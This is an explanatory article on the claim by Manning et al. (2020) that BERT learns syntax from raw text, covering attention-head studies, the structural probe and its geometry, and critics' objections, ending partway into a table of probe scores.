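# Does BERT learn syntax from raw text? The claim of Manning et al. (2020), its evidence and its critics

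## What the 2020 paper claimed, and the background needed to judge it

BERT is a neural network for processing text that Google researchers released in 2018. Its training consists mainly of guessing hidden words in English text, while an algorithm adjusts the network until its guesses are good. In *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020) argued that a network trained this way learns "major aspects" of the hierarchical structure of sentences without labelled examples of that structure. Four of the five authors worked at Stanford University and the fifth, Omer Levy, at Facebook. The paper grew out of a 2019 colloquium on the science of deep learning and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

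Judging the claim requires some knowledge of what linguists mean by sentence structure and what a network like BERT does with a sentence.

### Sentences as trees

Manning and colleagues opened with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." It contains the string "the store was out of food", which would be grammatical and plausible by itself, but readers understand that the chef is the one without food. To do this, they have to recognise "who ran to the store" as a clause that modifies "chef", and then connect "was" to "chef" across that clause, a link that word order does not make explicit.

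Linguists draw such connections as trees. In a dependency tree, the nodes are the words of the sentence, and every word except the root attaches to exactly one other word, its head word. The attached word is the dependent. "Chef" is the subject of "was", so "was" is the head word and "chef" its dependent. Each edge is labeled with the grammatical relation, such as subject or direct object.

The syntactic distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied one of the two lines of research behind the PNAS paper, gives the distances for the chef sentence. "Chef" is at distance 1 from "was". "Store" is at distance 4, because the path runs from "store" to "to", the verb of the relative clause, "chef" and then "was". In linear distance, which counts positions, "store" is right beside "was" and "chef" is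 six positions away. A model that tracked only which words are neighbours would wrongly pick "store" as the subject.

The distances also determine the tree, except for the direction of each edge, which shows which of the two words is the head. The chef sentence has eleven words and therefore 55 pairs of words, and the ten pairs at distance 1 are the tree's edges. So anyone who can recover all the syntactic distances from a network's internal states can draw the tree without the directions. The second half of the PNAS paper relies on this.

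Trees of this kind are an analysis, and linguists draw them in more than one way. Most theoretical linguists prefer phrase structure, which groups words into nested phrases. Computational linguists mostly use dependencies, as did Manning and colleagues, who noted that the two approaches carry similar but not generally identical information. Dependency schemes also differ. Universal Dependencies, a widely used one, attaches "store" directly to "ran" and attaches the preposition to "store".

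A treebank is a collection of sentences that people have annotated with trees. The best known for English is the Penn Treebank, whose *Wall Street Journal* portion supplied the test sentences for much of the work on BERT. Manning (2022) recalls in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* that when digital text became plentiful in the 1990s, researchers tried to extract language structure from it, largely by counting, with little success. Most of the field therefore turned to annotating sentences by hand and training parsers, programs that assign a tree to a sentence, to imitate the annotations. These parsers worked well, but the annotation took a lot of human labour. Because the parsers were trained on the correct trees, training them did not reveal how a learner might find structure from sentences alone.

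### What BERT computes

BERT splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. The starting vector combines the token's identity with its position in the input. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The base-sized model that Manning and colleagues used to study attention has 12 layers, and each vector has 768 numbers.

Words influence one another inside a layer through attention heads. The base model has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. Each head computes three shorter vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update "was", the head multiplies the query of "was" with the key of every token in the sentence, scales the results and converts them into positive weights that add to one. Its output for "was" is the weighted average of the value vectors. If "chef" has a weight of 0.8, that output comes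 largely from "chef". The layer combines the outputs of its 12 heads, passes them through a small network and sends the result to the next layer.

BERT produces a contextual vector for each word at each layer, meaning that the vector depends on the surrounding sentence. Older methods such as word2vec stored one vector per vocabulary item, so "store" had the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vector for "store" can carry information about the word's place in a syntax tree, but nothing in the design requires a tree. Each token's vector can include information from any other token in the input, and the model's weights are learned in training.

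BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens of English from Wikipedia and books. The training procedure selects about 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaces most of them with a special mask symbol. From the final vector at each selected position, the network computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct token more probable. This is called self-supervision because the text supplies both the input and the correct answer. BERT was also trained to predict whether two input sentences were adjacent in the original text, a task that likewise involves no syntax trees. Descriptions of BERT often leave out this second task, but *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of the model, describes it.

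*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates how learning syntax could help a network predict words. Suppose we read at the start of a story that the chef who went to the store was out of food. In the next sentence, the chef might find no food there and go to another store, or the sentence might be "After stocking up on ingredients, the chef returned to the restaurant." The second is much more likely, but only to a reader who has understood that the chef, not the store, was out of food. A network that represented the link between "chef" and "was" would therefore predict the following words better. The example makes it plausible that a network learns syntax by predicting words, but doesn't show that it does, since a network may also predict well from cruder cues, such as which words tend to occur together.

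BERT represents each word as 768 unlabelled numbers, so testing the hypothesis requires a way to detect syntactic information in them. Researchers usually use a probe, a small supervised model trained to predict a linguistic property from the internal states of another model, which stays frozen while the probe learns. Hewitt and Manning (2019) devised the structural probe to test for whole syntax trees. It multiplies every contextual vector by the same matrix, chosen so that the squared distances between the resulting points match the syntactic distances in a treebank as closely as possible.

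A probe of this sort must be trained on annotated trees, even though BERT was not. According to the blog post, this means the probe tests whether the model encodes a phenomenon in a form that this particular probe can extract, whereas researchers want to know whether the model learned it.

### Why the claim mattered

Many linguists would have predicted a negative result. In Manning and colleagues' account of the prevailing view, one might expect a system trained on word prediction to become a "giant associational learning machine", full of statistics about how often "kitchen" follows "restaurant", perhaps with some basic knowledge of sequences, such as that adjectives commonly precede nouns in English. They wrote that linguists had long regarded language models as inadequate and of no scientific interest, while grudgingly accepting that the models were useful in engineering. Linguists were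 at least too quick to dismiss language models if BERT's internal states contain something close to the trees in a linguistics textbook.

The claim also had practical importance for engineers. Much work in language processing had used labels for parts of speech and syntax to help with other tasks. If a network learns the same information from unlabelled text, the paper says, building large annotated corpora by hand may no longer be necessary for many tasks. Manning et al. also thought their finding helped explain why BERT and its relatives had brought such large improvements across language-understanding tasks.

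The logical problem of language acquisition is the old puzzle of how children arrive at a grammar when they hear sentences but do not see trees. Part of the difficulty is that children hear mostly positive evidence, meaning examples of what people do say, and get few reliable reports of what would be ungrammatical. Manning and colleagues stated that they were not modelling human learning, and that their networks get far more text than a child and no physical world to go with it. But they held that the work bears on the puzzle, because it shows a system acquiring language structure from positive evidence alone.

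### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

1. Particular attention heads in BERT track particular grammatical relations. One matches direct objects with their verbs, for example, and another matches determiners with their nouns.
2. A single linear map, applied to BERT's contextual vectors, approximately recovers the syntactic distances between words, and with them much of the tree.
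3. Comparable representations that lack the training do much worse under the same test.
4. BERT's pretraining included no trees or other grammatical labels.

Conclusion: BERT learned the structure from text, by learning to predict words.

The finding about attention heads concerns individual relations, which are read off weights that BERT computes anyway. The linear map concerns the whole tree, but it comes from a trained probe. Neither finding alone would support the conclusion, because a powerful enough probe might build trees out of almost anything. The comparison with untrained representations is meant to exclude that possibility. Hewitt and Manning reported that suitable maps exist for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier network also trained on raw text, "but not in baselines". Their baselines included word vectors without any context and vectors that a network with random weights had mixed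 with their context. That random network had an architecture like ELMo's, however, so the comparison is less direct evidence about BERT than a comparison with an untrained BERT would be.

The absence of trees from pretraining is the least controversial premise. It excludes one explanation, that BERT copied human annotations, and leaves others standing.

### Where the argument can fail

Critics have mostly accepted the measurements and disputed what Manning and colleagues inferred from them. The argument requires four inferences, each of which can be questioned.

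A probe is trained on a treebank, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned there rather than information in the model. Rogers and colleagues ask to what extent the result still depends on the original model if a more complex probe recovers more information. The main defence of the structural probe is that it is deliberately simple. It is a linear map, which can rotate, stretch and discard dimensions, but it processes each word's vector separately and has no access to the rest of the sentence. Researchers came to disagree about whether this kind of simplicity is enough and how to measure it.

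Even if the information is in the model, it may not be syntax. In ordinary text, words joined by an edge in the syntax tree also tend to be close together and related in meaning. In "the green tree", "green" modifies "tree", but the two words would be associated even without that grammatical link. A probe could use nearness and association and still draw many correct edges. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested this with sentences that keep their grammar but contain nonsense words. In most cases the trained models still beat the baselines, but their lead shrank substantially, by 53% for BERT with one probe. This suggests that the original score measured syntax only in part.

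A network can also encode information without using it to make predictions. Rogers and colleagues quote an earlier study's warning that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." They also cite experiments by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT's predictions did not change when she shuffled the word order, truncated the sentences or removed subjects and objects. They concluded that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT does not need to rely on it for its tasks. They thought the second more likely, because other researchers had found that extra training on parsing made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks. But their survey also reports that, when filling in blanks, BERT respects subject-verb agreement even in meaningless sentences and with distracting clauses between the subject and verb, which should be hard for a network that does not use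 syntax.

The last inference goes from structure that researchers found in BERT to structure that BERT learned from raw text. Nobody supplied trees, but BERT's designers chose the attention mechanism, the encoding of position and the training task, and any of these might favour certain kinds of structure. Success on 3.3 billion tokens also does not show whether the amount of language that a child hears would be enough. These questions matter to someone who argues about innate grammar, but an engineer who wants to save on annotation can ignore where the structure came from.

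### How strongly the authors put it

In their PNAS paper, Manning et al. qualify their central result. The abstract describes a linear transformation that captures distances in parse trees "to a surprising degree", which allows "approximate reconstruction" of the trees that linguists normally assume. They later write that BERT's encoding of a sentence includes the information in such trees "to a large extent". These statements do not claim that BERT has a grammar or that it parses sentences.

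Manning et al. hedged about quantity but chose bolder verbs. They wrote that they "demonstrate" that the models learn this structure, and that their probes show "these models know about each of these types of linguistic information", meaning word classes, syntactic relations and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). A probe alone can support "approximately", but "know" and "learn" need the further inferences, and most of the later criticism concerns those two words. The blog post made the safer claim that the geometry of English parse trees is "approximately discoverable" in the geometry of the models.

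Retellings of the claim soon dropped its qualifications. In Stanford HAI's news article *How AI Systems Use Mad Libs to Teach Themselves Grammar* (2020), Manning says that models "self-organize to discover and learn the structure of human language" and that this is "similar to what a human child does". The comparison with a child does not fit well with the statement in Manning et al. (2020) that they made no attempt to model human learning. Two years later, Manning wrote that work had shown that these models "learn and represent the syntactic structure of a sentence", omitting the earlier qualifiers "approximately" and "major aspects". In the university lecture slides *Neural Language Models and BERT*, O'Connor (2023) wrote that BERT "learns useful linguistic structure by itself!"

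Research papers have often treated the matter as settled too. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) states plainly that the activations of self-supervised models represent syntactic structure, and cites Hewitt and Manning's study among its support. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi goes furthest. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, he argues that the success of large models undermines virtually every strong claim that generative linguists have made for the innateness of language. He draws on far more than BERT and its trees, and the PNAS paper neither states his conclusion nor has the evidence to support it.

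Specialists who reviewed the whole literature were more reserved. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) collected 337 studies of syntax in models of BERT's general type and still listed as an open question how far such models learn syntax from prediction alone. BERT accounted for 30% of the results in their database. They had hoped to map what is known across these studies but gave up because the concepts and methods differed too much to combine the results. Probing, the method behind the tree result, also became less common. Among studies of models that, like BERT, read a sentence in both directions, the number using probes fell from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023.

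## Attention heads that pick out grammatical relations

The evidence about attention heads comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by four of the PNAS paper's five authors. The study compared the attention weights of all 144 heads in the base-sized BERT with grammatical relations annotated by people. Manning and colleagues reused this analysis and refer readers to the 2019 study's code. The figures below also come from that study.

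### A classifier that needs no training

Clark and colleagues treated each attention head as a ready-made classifier that takes a word as input and outputs whichever other word gets the most attention from it. They used the *Wall Street Journal* portion of the Penn Treebank only to score the outputs, so the classifiers could not have learned their grammar from it.

Clark and his co-authors first had to convert attention between tokens into attention between words, because BERT splits about 8% of the words in this data into pieces. They added up the attention going to the pieces of a word and averaged the attention coming from them. Suppose BERT splits a noun in two. If a verb's attention to the pieces is 0.2 and 0.3, its attention to the noun is 0.5. If the pieces' attention to the verb is 0.6 and 0.4, the noun's attention to the verb is the average, 0.5. The attention weights from each word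 still add up to one.

McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, use the sentence "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture". "Sculpture" is the direct object, and its head word is "showed". Suppose an attention head distributes the attention of "sculpture" with these invented weights: 0.45 to "showed", 0.2 to "visitor", 0.1 to "guide", 0.05 to "a", and 0.2 to the separator token, a special symbol that marks the end of each text in BERT's input. The scoring ignores special symbols and takes the word with the most attention as the answer, so "showed" is counted as correct.

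A correct answer is weak evidence if a simpler rule would also have given it, so for each relation Clark's team looked for the fixed offset that worked best. For direct objects, the best rule is to choose the word two places to the left of the object. This works in "The guide showed the sculpture", where only "the" comes between the verb and its object. In the longer sentence, the word two places to the left of "sculpture" is "visitor", so the rule fails.

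The study scored each attention head in both directions, from dependent to head word and from head word to dependent. For every relation in its main table except the object of a preposition, the better direction was from dependent to head word. Clark and colleagues think this is because a dependent has exactly one head word, while a head word can have several dependents. "Showed" has three in the example, so an attention head starting from "showed" would have to divide its attention among them or attend to only one. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may work from the dependent to find the head word. That would be harder for relations whose head words vary widely, and the paper reports that structural probes recover such relations less well.

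### Strong and weak relations

The table shows the best attention head for selected relations. "8-10" means the tenth attention head in layer 8, and the arrows run from the dependent to its head word.

| Relation | Example | Best attention head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | a → sculpture | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | sculpture → showed | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
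| Object of preposition | table → on | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjectival modifier | green → tree | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun compound | kitchen → door | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | guide → showed | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Clausal complement | left → said, in "said she left" | 8-1 | 48.8% | 12.4% |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

For determiners, direct objects and objects of prepositions, the attention head beats the positional rule by more than 40 percentage points. For noun compounds it does no better than always choosing the next word, so its 70.4% accuracy is not evidence that it picks out a grammatical relation. For clausal complements its accuracy is only 48.8%, but the best positional rule reaches just 12.4%.

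The relation that matters in the chef sentence is the subject. The best attention head identifies subjects correctly 58.5% of the time, a middling result that is 13 points above the rule that picks the next word. That figure is an average over all subjects, many of which are right beside their verbs, so we cannot tell from it whether the attention head would connect "chef" to "was" across a relative clause. McGee and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention between related words dropped when there was syntactically distracting material between them.

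The test behind these percentages takes the direct objects from the treebank and checks whether the attention head links them to the right verbs. It does not count how often the same head links a noun to a verb when the noun is not that verb's object. A head that linked every noun to the nearest verb on its left would therefore do well on direct objects, and better than a fixed offset, without distinguishing them from other nouns.

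In possessives such as "the chef's knife", the treebank makes "chef" the dependent of "knife", while attention head 7-6 treats the "'s" as the dependent. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, which contributed to the attention head's score of 80.5% on possessives. They argue that such deviations show that the behaviour is a by-product of training and that BERT did not copy a human design. Their argument is reasonable, but counting the deviation as correct also means that the scorers decided which departures from the treebank to accept.

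No attention head does well at syntax as a whole. The best one finds the right head word for 34.5% of all words (last row of the table), compared with 26.3% for attaching every word to the word on its right. The study itself declines to say that "individual attention heads capture dependency structure as a whole".

### Coreference

The same method works for coreference, such as the link between "the chef" and a later "she", which usually depends on meaning and often spans longer distances than syntactic relations do. Clark and colleagues took documents with annotated coreference, cut them to 128 tokens, and checked whether the main word of each mention attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing.

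Attention head 5-4 chose the correct mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention got 27%, and picking the nearest one with the same main word got 52%. A rule-based system that compared full strings, then main words, then number, gender and person got 69%.

The attention head's lead over simple word matching is largest where the two mentions are likely to use different words. For mentions built around a common noun, the head scores 58% and word matching 40%. For pronouns, the scores are 64% and 47%. The lead is only six points for proper names, which people tend to repeat. Manning et al. suggest that the attention head can match synonyms loosely. A specialised neural system reached 83%, but it was tested on full documents and used a different method of detecting mentions, so the comparison is rough.

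### Combining the attention heads

If one attention head handles determiners and another handles objects, whatever BERT has of syntax is spread across many of them. To measure the total, Clark and colleagues did train a probe, in effect a small parser that takes attention weights as its input. For a word j and a candidate head word i, the simpler version computes

score(i, j) = Σₖ [ wₖ · aₖ(i→j) + uₖ · aₖ(j→i) ]

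where aₖ(i→j) is the weight that word i gives to word j in attention head k. Exponentiating the scores of all the candidates and dividing each by the total gives the probability that i is the head word of j. Training on the treebank sets only the numbers w and u, two for each attention head, or 288 in all.

This version finds the right head word for 61% of words. It gives each attention head the same weight for every pair of words, so it cannot rely on 8-11 for determiners and on 8-10 for objects. The second version computes w and u from the GloVe vectors of the two words (GloVe, like word2vec, stores one fixed vector per vocabulary item), so it can give most of the weight to 8-11 when the words are "the" and "cat". It finds the right head word for 77% of words.

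Only part of the 77% can be credited to BERT, because a small network given just GloVe vectors and the distance between the words got 58%. That is a high score for a parser with no access to the rest of the sentence, and attention alone beats it by only three points. The 19-point gap between 58% and 77% is a better argument for BERT, since both models use GloVe vectors.

A further baseline used the second probe on a version of BERT with trained word and position embeddings but random weights elsewhere. It scored 30%, which shows that training gave the attention weights their information. The low score is also partly an effect of the probe's design. The word vectors enter the formula only as multipliers of attention weights, so knowing the words helps little if the attention is uninformative. The 58% figure is therefore a better measure of how well a probe can do from words alone.

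The authors also noted that 77% is close to the structural probe's score, and concluded that BERT's vectors contain little more syntactic information than its attention. They warned that the two scores are not directly comparable, which weakens the conclusion.

### Choosing the best of many

An obvious objection is that the researchers picked the attention heads after seeing the results. The accuracy for each relation is the best of 288 candidates (144 heads in two directions), and some candidates will do well by luck.

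Luck cannot explain much of it, however. Suppose a relation occurs 1,000 times in the test data, and all 288 candidates have a true accuracy of 40%. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 44%. This is far below the 86.8% for direct objects, although luck could easily produce the 0.2-point lead for noun compounds.

A better check is to search the same number of attention heads in an untrained network. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, using a different treebank and the large version of BERT, which has 384 heads. The best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for the best fixed offset. In a BERT with random weights, the best head scored 12.9%. *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?* reports a similar gap for direct objects in Chinese, with 74.6% for the attention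 head and 28.4% for the fixed offset, but the two tied at 90.3% for compounds.

Htut and colleagues tested whether a single attention head encodes a whole parse tree. They treated the head's weights as a network of links between words and computed the maximum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the greatest total weight. Even though they supplied the correct root, the resulting trees were hardly more accurate than a chain linking each word to the next. They concluded that BERT has attention heads that specialise in particular relations but none that parses whole sentences.

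Their results for RoBERTa are a further reason for caution. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, was trained longer on more text, and does better on a wide range of language tasks. Yet its best attention head for direct objects scored only 69.3%, and its best head for determiners scored 74.4%, compared with 96.3% for BERT's. RoBERTa is unlikely to have learned less grammar than BERT, so the accuracy of the single best head is probably a poor measure of what a model has learned. A model can also spread a relation over several heads.

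### Attention to the separator token

Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in BERT's middle layers (6 to 10) goes to the separator token rather than to words. This token occurs twice in a typical input of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention.

The authors think an attention head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply. For example, in head 8-10, which picks out direct objects, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. The authors also estimated that small changes in attention to the separator would make very little difference to BERT's predictions from layer 5 onwards, where this attention becomes high. If the separator instead collected information about the whole passage for other heads to use, it should attend broadly to the passage, but over 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other separator.

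If this is right, attention to the separator supports the case for specialised attention heads, because it shows that head 8-10 is at least selective about parts of speech, though not whether it can tell objects from other nouns. The scoring leaves out the special symbols, but the authors report that including them makes little difference to the accuracy of most attention heads.

### Does attention explain what a model does?

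A separate dispute concerns whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts or answer questions. One network classified a film review as negative while giving high attention to the word "waste". When Jain and Wallace constructed different weights that emphasised "was" instead, the prediction stayed practically the same, so the high attention to "waste" did not establish that the word was the reason for the prediction. Across their tasks, attention also correlated only weakly with other measures of how much each word mattered.

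Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this experiment detaches the attention weights from the network that computes them. Training adjusts the attention mechanism together with the rest of the network, and it did not produce the alternative weights. They also argued that attention may offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one. On some of the datasets, a network with uniform attention did about as well as the original. Those tasks did not need attention, so being able to change the weights without affecting the predictions shows little.

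Jain and Wallace, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, ran their main experiments on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, not on BERT, which has 12 layers of attention, each feeding the next. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about training still applies to BERT. Head 8-10 learned its weights in training, so its tendency to link objects to verbs needs explaining. Jain and Wallace's warning also applies, since a striking pattern of weights may have little effect on the output.

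In answer to Jain and Wallace, Clark and colleagues wrote that they wanted to know what information a model has learned. For that purpose, they argued, finding an attention head that has learned a syntactic relation is important even if the model does not always use the head in a later task. This is a fair defence of their study, but it leaves open whether BERT needs these heads to predict words.

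### Syntactic attention heads in newer models

Researchers still use this method. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning (2026)* adapts it to left-to-right models like GPT-2 by taking the larger of the two attention weights between a pair of words. McGee and colleagues ran a version of it on BERT, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They found specialised attention heads in all three, though in Llama 2 the best head for adverbs beat the positional rule by only about two points.

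McGee's group then tested whether these attention heads respond to grammar alone. They compared sentences like "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" with "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". The second is strange, but its grammar is clear, and "visitor" is now the direct object. A head that tracked only syntax should link "visitor" to "showed" as strongly as it linked "sculpture" to "showed" in the first. Instead, attention between the related words was weaker in the implausible sentences for four of the six relations tested in BERT and all four in Llama 2. The results held after controlling for how often the words occur together and how similar they are in meaning.

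In the implausible sentences, "sculpture" and its counterparts gave more attention to the verb on average than the real direct objects did, in all three models. The name "direct-object attention head" is therefore somewhat overstated, since the head responds to grammar and plausibility together. It can still serve as evidence of syntax, because people also use meaning when they parse. McGee and colleagues regard the result as a similarity between the models and human readers.

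Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model uses such heads, a question Clark's team had set aside. GPT-2 has four attention heads that link verbs to their subjects. They gave the model openings such as "The flower by the bed is" and forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "bed". If the model relies on these heads to identify the subject, it should prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word.

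They measured the preference on a scale where 1 means the model predicts as if "flower" were the only noun, and 0 as if "bed" were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. For comparison, they forced four randomly chosen attention heads in the same way. The syntactic heads did not have a significantly larger effect than the random ones on the measure based on pairs of words, but they narrowly did on a measure based on all possible next words. The experiment covers only 48 sentences and one small model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that these four attention heads are how GPT-2 finds subjects. The information may also reach the prediction by other routes.

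However, a single attention head can strongly affect a model's predictions. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B predicts "is" or "are" after "The key to the cabinet". They searched for attention heads by their effect on the prediction instead of by where the attention goes. Replacing one head's output with its average value reduced the model's preference for the correct verb by 67%. Replacing it with the head's output for "The keys to the cabinet" moved the prediction 68% of the way towards the plural. This head took over the role from two others during training.

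The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they used different models, tasks and interventions. Yao's group changed everything the attention head contributed, while Timkey and Linzen changed only where four attention heads got their information. But the contrast suggests that Clark's method, which chooses attention heads by how closely they resemble a dependency relation, may not be the best way to find the heads that the model's grammar depends on.

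Some of the processing also happens outside attention, where attention weights alone would not reveal it. The circuit that Yao and colleagues isolated has one attention head and 18 neurons, which belong to the small networks that process each word's vector separately after the attention step. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units (2025)* reports that, across several newer models, agreement draws mainly on units in these small networks. Attention units matter more for relations that tend to span longer distances, such as the link between a question word and the gap it fills in "What did the chef cook?"

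## Trees as distances: the structural probe

No attention head came close to containing a whole tree. Manning and colleagues used the structural probe to look for whole trees in BERT's contextual vectors. Hewitt and Manning had introduced the probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019).

### How the probe works

Let hᵢ be the contextual vector of word i at one layer of the network, a list of m numbers. The probe multiplies every such vector by the same matrix B, which has k rows and m columns, so that each word becomes a point with k coordinates. Its estimate of the syntactic distance between words i and j is

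‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The double bars mean ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Squaring the length removes the square root, so the estimate is the sum of the squared differences between the two points' coordinates.

Training on a treebank sets the numbers in B. Write t(i, j) for the true syntactic distance and |s| for the number of words in sentence s. The training algorithm looks for the B that minimises

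Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | t(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The inner sum adds the errors for all pairs of words in a sentence. Dividing by |s|², the number of pairs, stops long sentences from dominating. Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on the standard training portion of the Penn Treebank, converted to dependency trees. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. They thought this would, if anything, understate BERT's performance.

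Hewitt and Manning wanted the matrix to be able to discard most of a vector's contents, because a network has to store much besides syntax in each vector and probably uses only part of it to encode the tree.

Distances do not show which of two words joined by an edge is the head. A separate probe, with its own matrix, was therefore trained to predict each word's depth, which is the number of edges between the word and the root of the tree. It estimates depth as the squared length of the transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², so the root should lie near the origin, with deeper words farther out. Of two words joined by an edge, the deeper one is the dependent.

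Predicted distances are rarely whole numbers, so we cannot draw an edge wherever the distance is 1. Hewitt and Manning instead computed the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from nearest to farthest and join each pair unless earlier edges already connect the two words. This produces a tree for any set of vectors, even random ones, so only the tree's agreement with the treebank counts as evidence.

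### A four-word example

In "She ate red apples", the root is "ate". "She" and "apples" attach to it, and "red" attaches to "apples". Suppose the probe places the words at these points:

| Word | Point | Squared length | Depth in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ate | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| She | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| apples | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| red | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The squared lengths equal the depths. The squared distances also equal the path lengths for all six pairs:

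| Pair | Difference between the points | Squared distance | Edges on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| She, ate | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| ate, apples | (0, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| apples, red | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| She, apples | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| ate, red | (0, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| She, red | (1, −1, −1) | 3 | 3 |

A real probe makes errors. Suppose it predicts 1.1 for "ate" and "red", 1.3 for "apples" and "red", and the correct values for the other four pairs. (Moving "red" to about (−0.45, 0.40, 0.86) has this effect.) The spanning tree starts with the two edges of length 1, which link "She" and "apples" to "ate". The next shortest edge, between "ate" and "red" at 1.1, completes the tree. The correct edge between "apples" and "red" is left out because those words are already connected through "ate".

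The undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS, is the share of true edges that the predicted tree contains, ignoring direction and label. The predicted tree here has two of the three true edges, so its UUAS is 2/3, or 66.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Hewitt and Manning leave out punctuation when they compute it.

Their other measure, the distance correlation (DSpr), uses all the distances. For each word, it compares the order of the other words by predicted distance with their order by true distance, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree. They agree for "She" and "ate". For "apples", the words "ate" and "red" should tie but do not, which gives 0.87. For "red", the nearest two words are swapped, which gives 0.5. The average over the four words is 0.84, so the error lowers the correlation by less than the UUAS, which it lowers by a third. For the published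 scores, Hewitt and Manning averaged over sentences of the same length and then over the lengths from 5 to 50 words.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because squaring worked better, and left the reason as an open question. They noted that taking the square root after training would not change the order of the distances, so it would not change the tree or the scores. The square matters only during training, which fits the distances to the path lengths.

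*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric reason for using squared distances. They can reproduce every tree exactly, while plain distances can do so only for a chain.

Squared distances can match the path lengths in any tree. Suppose each edge has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The root is at the origin, and each other word is one unit away from its head word, in the direction of the edge that joins them. If the path between two words has m edges, getting from one point to the other takes one unit step, forwards or backwards, along each of m perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance is 1 + 1 + … + 1 = m, the path length. The same argument for the path from the root shows that the squared length of a word's vector equals its depth. The points for "She ate red apples" are placed this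 way, with one axis for each edge.

Plain distances fail when a word R has three dependents, C₁, C₂ and C₃, as "showed" does in "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture". Each dependent must be at distance 1 from R and at distance 2 from the other dependents. Since 1 + 1 = 2, R must be the midpoint of the straight line between C₁ and C₂. By the same reasoning, R is also the midpoint between C₁ and C₃. Only one point can be opposite C₁ at the same distance from R, so C₂ and C₃ coincide, although they should be at distance 2 from each other. The tree therefore has no such embedding in any number of dimensions.

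Coenen and colleagues also proved that no power below 2 works for all trees. When a word has many dependents, the directions from the word to its dependents cannot all differ by much more than a right angle, so the squared distance between some pair of dependents is close to 2 or less. Once there are enough dependents, raising the plain distance to any power below 2 therefore gives less than 2, which is the distance between them in the tree. An older theorem shows that powers above 2 do work, but they knew of no simple way to picture the result.

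A network could get the perpendicular directions by chance, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. It could place each word by starting at the position of its head word and adding a random step of the right size. Attention heads that link dependents to their head words might supply the information for this, but Coenen and colleagues did not show that BERT builds its vectors this way.

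Ideally, every edge would have a squared length of 1, but they also found that in layer 16 of BERT-large the average varied by relation from about 1.2 to about 2.5. They took these systematic differences as a sign that BERT's vectors carry quantitative information that a dependency tree lacks. Long edges need not produce wrong trees, because an edge only has to be shorter than the competing ones to be included in the spanning tree. For example, the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was eaten", was among the longest, yet Vigneaux and colleagues found it among the relations that the probe recovers best in BERT-base.

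### The scores

Hewitt and Manning trained probes on each layer of BERT-base, BERT-large and ELMo, and tested them on held-out *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The table shows the best layers and the baselines. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the depth probe gives the true root the smallest depth.

| Source of the vectors or tree | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root accuracy | Depth correlation |
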